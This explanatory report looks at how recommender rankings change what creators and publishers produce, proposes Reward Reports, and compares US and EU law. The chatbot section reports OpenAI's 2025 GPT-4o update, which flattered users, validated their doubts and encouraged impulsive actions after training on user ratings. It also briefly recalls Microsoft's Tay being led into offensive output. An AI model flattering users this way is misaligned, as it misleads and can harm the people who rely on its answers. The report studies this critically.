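To reduce the bias, Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version of a recommender only on data from its own test group, so that neither version learns from the other's users. They also suggest expanding tests until half of all users receive the new version. But both groups would still be watching videos by the same creators. Suppose a new ranking rule rewards clickbait, and creators respond by making videos that people in both groups watch for 5% less time. Watch time then falls by 5% in both groups, so comparing them shows almost no harm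 from the change. Zheng and Zhao mainly worry that companies will reject good changes, but the same flaw can also lead companies to approve bad ones.

An experiment in India shows how a trial can exclude creators' responses almost entirely. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, while 6 million control users kept their usual feed. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts targeting India's Muslim minority. Over a month, treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, because they became 18% more likely to share one when they saw it.

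These results show what personalization does to viewers when the supply of posts stays the same. Kalra explains in a footnote that creators' incentives did not change because the treatment covered only 1% of users. A creator who lost every treated viewer would typically have lost about 1% of their audience, which is little reason to make different videos. If some creators had responded anyway, both groups could have seen their new posts, so comparing the groups would have missed most of the effect.

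A fixed supply of posts helps Kalra isolate what viewers want, but it is a limitation for Kalra's conclusion that blanket regulation of algorithms may be less effective than people hope. If a law required random feeds for everyone, people who make toxic posts would lose the extra reach that personalization gives them. They might then make fewer toxic posts, or post more often to make up for the lost reach, and the experiment gives no evidence for either response.

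### When producers change what they make

Researchers looking for exo-feedback therefore need a change that affects a whole platform and a way to estimate what producers would have done without it. Facebook's frequent ranking changes have provided several opportunities.

In early 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Metz reported for CNN Business that this metric assigned points to likes, comments and other interactions, and that it also depended on the relationship between the people involved. According to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), some European political parties told Facebook that the change had made them shift their policy positions to do better on the platform. The newspaper also reported that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and parties turning toward outrage. The parties' statements are first-hand accounts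 of exo-feedback, although parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning.

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) quantify the same change. They collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, took a 10% sample, and classified the posts as political or not. In the first year after the change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast based on earlier years. The increase reached 22.1% by the fourth year, but the number of political posts barely changed.

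Zaman and colleagues counted the posts that Facebook pages published, whether or not anyone saw them, so their data cannot support their conclusion that Facebook filtered nonpolitical posts out of people's feeds. Taken at face value, the counts mean that pages published less nonpolitical material. If politics made up 18% of posts beforehand, the study's overall average, the drop would be about a sixth in the first year. That would be exo-feedback, and better evidence of it than Zaman and colleagues claim. However, they had no comparison group of pages unaffected by the change, so other events in 2018 may have contributed.

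Newspapers allow a better comparison because they also publish in print, where no algorithm ranks the stories. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated its ranking to favor quality news. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, used German newspapers' print editions to estimate what the papers would have posted without the updates. In this case, the newspapers responded as Facebook wanted. They posted about 30% more substantive political news, and each paper's posts covered a wider range of political viewpoints.

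Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the political slant of print and online headlines for the same articles in major American newspapers, measuring slant by counting phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in users' feeds. Before the announcement, each additional point of slant in a print headline was associated with an additional 0.71 points of difference between the print and online versions. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41. The headlines' emotional tone and the number of posts did not change. Views per post fell by about 27%, but people who saw a post were as likely to engage with it as before. This suggests that editors were responding to the platform rather than to a change in readers' tastes.

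This is strong evidence that a ranking change can quickly alter what producers publish. But online headlines moved toward print, which is not the same as becoming more neutral. Shen's regressions also show that when a print headline was slanted, the online version matched its slant more closely than before. The most likely explanation, which Shen also gives, is that editors put less effort into adapting political headlines for Facebook once doing so was less worthwhile. The measure of slant is also fairly crude. It scored an online headline about repealing the "Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning and the print version, about dismantling "the Care Act", as neutral.

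Shen also estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the extra slant in online news. The estimate comes from a model of how readers, Facebook and news outlets make decisions, so it is less certain than the change in headlines.

Other responses take longer. Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, followed 20 French news outlets after Instagram began promoting video in May 2022. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of their posts that contained video by an average of 5%. Most of that increase came only after late July, when protests had led Instagram to reconsider the change. Bauer and Soulié suggest that the outlets needed time to learn. Producing good video takes more practice than rewording a headline, so a trial lasting a few weeks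 could miss this kind of exo-feedback even if it covered the whole platform.

### Creators and the YouTube examples

Much of the evidence on individual creators concerns what they believe about algorithms. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, a 2026 paper on comment moderation, reviews studies of how creators try to become more visible. Some think that algorithms favor provocative content and adjust their work accordingly, sometimes by making clickbait or posting about conspiracies. Others ask viewers to comment, and some suspect that even toxic comments help a post spread. This supports the white paper's suggestion that a recommender can push video makers toward outrage and conspiracy. It also means that a false belief about what the algorithm favors can change what creators make, if enough of them hold it.

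The white paper's YouTube examples provide weaker support. Gilbert and colleagues cite reports that YouTube promoted disturbing children's videos, radicalized viewers and disrupted daily life in Brazil, and they describe such risks as "not speculative". The examples rely on journalism and commentary, and the claims about radicalization mainly concern what YouTube showed people, not how video makers responded. Gilbert and colleagues note that recommendations account for over 70% of views, but we can't tell from that figure what people would have watched without recommendations.

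Later research has weakened the radicalization claim. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2023). A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most viewing of alternative and extremist channels, and often subscribed to them. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them. The company had already reduced recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, so the study cannot rule out a stronger effect before then.

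The children's videos are a better example of exo-feedback. James Bridle's 2017 essay, which Gilbert and colleagues cite, describes channels that mass-produced videos around popular keywords. The essay makes it plausible that producers were responding to YouTube's recommender, but its examples cannot show how much of this material the recommender caused.

### A chatbot trained on user ratings

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

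OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in A/B tests seemed to like it.

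This case shows only behavioral feedback. Users rated answers, and OpenAI used those ratings to change the model's policy. It would become exo-feedback if users got used to the chatbot's praise and began to give frank answers a thumbs-down, which changed the ratings that OpenAI used to train later versions. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of this, and three days left little time for it to happen. The A/B tests seem to have measured users' preferences correctly, but those preferences were a poor guide to which answers were good for users. This is a different failure from the one Zheng and Zhao describe.

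## Reward Reports and the legal remedies

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with its sycophantic update only after withdrawing it. Gilbert and colleagues want developers to write a Reward Report before release, stating what the system optimizes and why, and to keep updating it with what happens after release.

Developers already used model cards and datasheets when the white paper came out. A model card describes a trained model, including its recommended uses, main performance figures and known ethical problems. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its contents and how people collected it. Nathan Lambert notes in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a page from an online course, that developers complete both when they create the model or dataset and don't update them as the model becomes part of a changing system.

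A Reward Report covers the optimization problem in one deployment. In the follow-up paper, Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every update would not be a substitute, because it would leave out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it and what evidence would change their minds. For a video recommender, a model card might give how accurately the system predicts watch time, while a Reward Report should also explain why the designers chose watch time, which other rewards they rejected and what they assumed about video makers.

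### The six parts

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics inside and outside the reward, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | The people and agencies affected, and how they can contest decisions |
| Implementation | The reward, environment, measurements, algorithm and data |
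| Evaluation | Test results, their validity, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | The review schedule, update triggers and changelog |

Several fields in a Reward Report are directly relevant to exo-feedback. Under "environment details", designers state which dynamics they have left out of the system and treated as drift. The video app's designers would write that they assume the supply of videos is fixed. In later versions of the report, they would record any way the actual supply differed from this assumption.

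Oversight metrics are figures that designers monitor but keep out of the reward, and the designers have to explain why they monitor each one and why they leave it out. The video company might track the share of new uploads that human reviewers consider clickbait. Goodhart's law is one reason to keep this figure out of the reward, since video makers would otherwise have more to gain from clickbait that reviewers miss. This protection is only partial, because engineers who keep adjusting the reward until the clickbait figure improves are optimizing it by hand.

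Update triggers are events that prompt a review ahead of schedule, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. The changelog lists each update, the reason for it and the lessons learned. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

### What the BlenderBot 3 report contains

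Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a chatbot that would improve through conversations with the public. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for it from Meta's published material, with some help from its designers.

The report is most useful on user ratings. Users could vote each message up or down and, after a down vote, choose a complaint such as "rude" or "off topic". Meta planned to train on this feedback after filtering out users who seemed hostile. But users of the largest version reacted positively to only 4% of messages and flagged just over 1% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people voted only on exceptional replies, so the chatbot may have been much worse than its low complaint rate suggested. They also doubt the tests before release, in which paid testers held conversations of only 15 messages.

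The report is much weaker on exo-feedback. In the field on drift, it states only that the chatbot runs online on personal computers and has no interface for use elsewhere. The field on measurement is blank, so readers can't tell whether a thumbs-up will mean the same thing a year later, when users may have grown used to the chatbot's manner.

Even the reward is unclear, because one field lists users' votes among the performance metrics and another describes the reward as based on minimizing safety risk. The writers add that Meta might reinterpret the system's goals after deployment. Meta had not published a retraining schedule, and by January 2023 its designers had not specified any event that would prompt an update. The writers suggest that a scandal might prompt one, such as the 2016 scandal over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users led into producing offensive messages. The changelog lists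 no changes to BlenderBot 3 because Meta had not made any.

The field on data does include one good question about exo-feedback: how will Meta update its troll detector as hostile users learn to evade it? The deployed detector changes users' behavior, which changes the data Meta trains on. Meta had not answered the question.

Some of these gaps exist because Meta didn't provide information. The empty answer on drift is harder to excuse, because the writers could have speculated without Meta's help about how users would adapt. Even people who invented the template can fill it in without thinking much about exo-feedback.

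### Films, games and a freeway exit

The other three examples give fuller answers. MovieLens is a film recommender that University of Minnesota researchers have run since 1997. Its Reward Report lists three sources of change: new films, users who join or leave, and shifting tastes. The report explains that the system accounts for none of them because it plans only one step ahead. The writers consider this appropriate because the site does not aim to shift what people watch, and outside events are more likely than the site to cause such changes. They also admit that the site's data are too coarse to reveal any effect it does have. For instance, the site records when people rate a film, which may be long after they watched it.

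The report on MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, treats improvement in human players as an oversight metric. Fan Hui, who played Go against the earlier program AlphaGo, credited it with his rise from 600th to 300th in the world rankings. Such improvement is a spillover, since MuZero learns by playing against itself and does not encounter the improved humans in training.

The Project Flow report is hypothetical. In it, an RL system advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in Oakland, California, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. With the report's settings filled in, its reward at each moment is

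$$R = 25 - |25 - v| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(1 - h_i,\, 0)$$

where $v$ is the overall speed of traffic in meters per second and 25 is the desired speed. The gap in seconds between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle ahead is $h_i$, and any gap shorter than one second incurs a small penalty. If traffic moves at 20 meters per second and one car follows half a second behind another, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.05 = 19.95$. Traffic on nearby streets doesn't enter into it.

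In the invented changelog, officials report in April 2021 that the system is holding back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but don't change the reward. In May, they note that diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly. In June, residents complain about diesel vehicles driving through residential streets near the neighboring city of Emeryville. The officials consult the changelog, trace the problem to the system and set up a task force. The drivers' response is exo-feedback because it changes the mix of traffic the system handles.

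Gilbert and colleagues use this example to show how Reward Reports help, and the officials do find the cause through the changelog. But they had recorded a warning sign a month earlier and did not act on it. The report lets officials decide when a shift in an oversight metric is significant. A numerical threshold for diesel traffic could have forced a review in May. The metrics also covered only the exit, so the officials learned about the residential streets from the people who lived there.

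### Three branches of law

The white paper pairs each type of feedback with a branch of US law. Gilbert and colleagues pair control feedback with antitrust law, because a company that steers a whole city's traffic could gain monopoly power, and a record of alternative designs would help courts judge whether its chosen design unreasonably restricts competition. They pair behavioral feedback with liability law, where a negligence claim depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and a company could hardly deny this if its Reward Report had listed the risk.

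The proposed legal approach to exo-feedback draws on administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and apply rules. The analogy is that an agency has to protect a public domain in ways no statute can fully spell out, just as a deployed system encounters changes that its specification leaves out. The main concern is that agencies will hand over public functions to companies without noticing how the domain then changes. A company that shows it can optimize traffic lights might ask for more direct control of them. Or a government might use an RL system to decide which businesses to close in a pandemic. The officials wouldn't understand the technical choices behind the system's advice, and the company wouldn't have the expertise to judge how officials should use it. One possible remedy is to give such companies some of a regulator's duties, such as answering freedom-of-information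 requests.

Gilbert and colleagues propose two legal standards. The first is interoperability, meaning the coordination of information systems within and between organizations. A Reward Report would record which public infrastructure the designers used, what instructions officials gave them and which functions the agency handed over. If a vendor later added RL to software the agency already used, officials could compare its behavior with what they had authorized. They could also check whether the system had changed its surroundings in ways that made its reward easier to earn at the expense of people's rights.

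The second standard is the state action doctrine. Most rights in the US Constitution restrict the government and not private companies, and this doctrine determines when private conduct counts as the government's. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who study AI and law, proposed applying it to AI systems that governments buy from vendors. They suggested three tests:

- **Public function:** Does the company perform a function that the government has traditionally and exclusively performed?
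- **Compulsion:** Did the government coerce the company or significantly encourage what it did?
- **Joint participation:** Is the company's role "pervasively entwined" with public institutions and officials?

A company that ran traffic lights together with city engineers might meet the third test. A video recommender, the standard example of exo-feedback, would probably meet none of the tests, because recommending videos has never been a government function and officials don't usually take part in it. Even where the doctrine applies, it only prohibits violations of constitutional rights, and heavy traffic can make a street miserable without violating those rights.

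Liability law may suit private systems better. The white paper mentions a possible claim against the operator of a self-driving fleet whose behavior lowers house prices in a neighborhood. It discusses this example under behavioral feedback, although falling house prices are a change in the wider domain. It would be difficult to prove that the fleet caused the fall, but a dated record of changes to the fleet's policy would help.

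Gilbert and colleagues also describe three groups of people who could use the reports:

- Trade regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could use them to question designers' assumptions and compare alternative designs.
- Agencies that set standards or oversee a particular domain could monitor harms there. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could refer to the reports in its AI risk framework, and the long-term aim is to certify systems for use in particular domains.
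- Civil society groups could look for effects that designers didn't anticipate, especially those that appear far from the system itself, and contribute what they find to later reports.

The third group is especially important for exo-feedback. In the Project Flow story, the residents noticed what the agencies had missed.

### Adoption and objections

There is little sign that any developer or regulator has adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues produced the published examples themselves, with some outside help, and said in their August 2022 post that they hoped these would inspire others. The project's website still advertised for interns and linked to its public repository in January 2026, but this is weak evidence that anyone is still adding reports, because old notices can stay up long after work has stopped. The project's papers describe no test of whether writing a Reward Report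 changes what designers decide.

One obstacle is that companies have little reason to write candid reports voluntarily. If the white paper is right about liability, they also have a reason not to, because listing a risk may give future claimants their evidence. On the Hugging Face page, Lambert argues that the public must take on the work while companies remain largely unregulated. That worked reasonably well for MovieLens, whose researchers had published its history, but much less well for BlenderBot 3. More convincingly, the white paper recommends making the reports part of external oversight in safety-critical domains, which would probably take a legal requirement.

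Companies may also object that rewards and rejected designs are trade secrets. Gilbert and colleagues want third parties to be able to audit design choices, so a company could give auditors the full report and publish a shorter one. Some secrecy is also reasonable because if a platform publishes exactly what its recommender rewards, video makers can tailor their work to it more quickly, which could increase the exo-feedback that the report is supposed to track.

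A deeper objection is that nobody can document an effect that nobody foresees. In their post, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues accept that exo-feedback is hard to predict and give this as the reason for documenting how the system and its surroundings change over time. This is a fair reply for effects that show up in something people already measure, but a weaker one for the rest, because designers have to choose oversight metrics before they know what will go wrong. Complaints from outsiders can reveal some of the effects those metrics miss, if designers have given outsiders a way to trigger a review.

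The studies of Facebook and news publishers depended on the few ranking changes whose dates the company had made public. If platforms published the date of every major change, researchers could look for producers' responses to many more of them, though even a complete changelog wouldn't show what caused a change in producers' behavior. Choosing which changes are major would be difficult. As Gilbert and colleagues noted in a 2022 workshop version of their paper, Facebook was balancing hundreds of parameters and updating them several times a day.

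### What EU law requires

European law already requires some of this documentation, or soon will. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and they must take measures against any such loops. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime.

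Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

The feedback clause could apply to a lender whose biased risk ratings help cause the defaults in its next round of training data, since the Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. But the clause concerns biased outputs, so it does not obviously cover an accurate recommendation that leads people to change what they produce. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it every few months. The Act does not generally class video recommenders as high-risk, so the standard example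 of exo-feedback falls outside both articles.

The largest video platforms instead fall under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2023, these companies have had to assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to public debate, elections, children and mental health. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks, and they must repeat the assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

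| Content of a Reward Report | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Digital Services Act (largest platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system optimizes | Yes, in the technical documentation | In part: the main ranking criteria and why some count for more |
| Dynamics left outside as drift | In part: design assumptions and biased feedback loops | No |
| Oversight metrics | In part: data on performance | In part: an assessment of listed risks, with no set metrics |
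| Review schedule and triggers | Ongoing monitoring and up-to-date documentation | Yearly, and before critical launches |
| Changelog | Yes, for relevant changes | No, only successive yearly reports |
| Publication | Mostly no; authorities can request the documentation | Yes, without confidential information |

Neither law requires designers to list the human responses they left out of a system's specification. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform should consider whether its recommender is pushing publishers toward outrage, since that could harm public debate. But the platform doesn't have to state beforehand how it expects publishers to respond, so auditors have no prediction to compare with what publishers later do.
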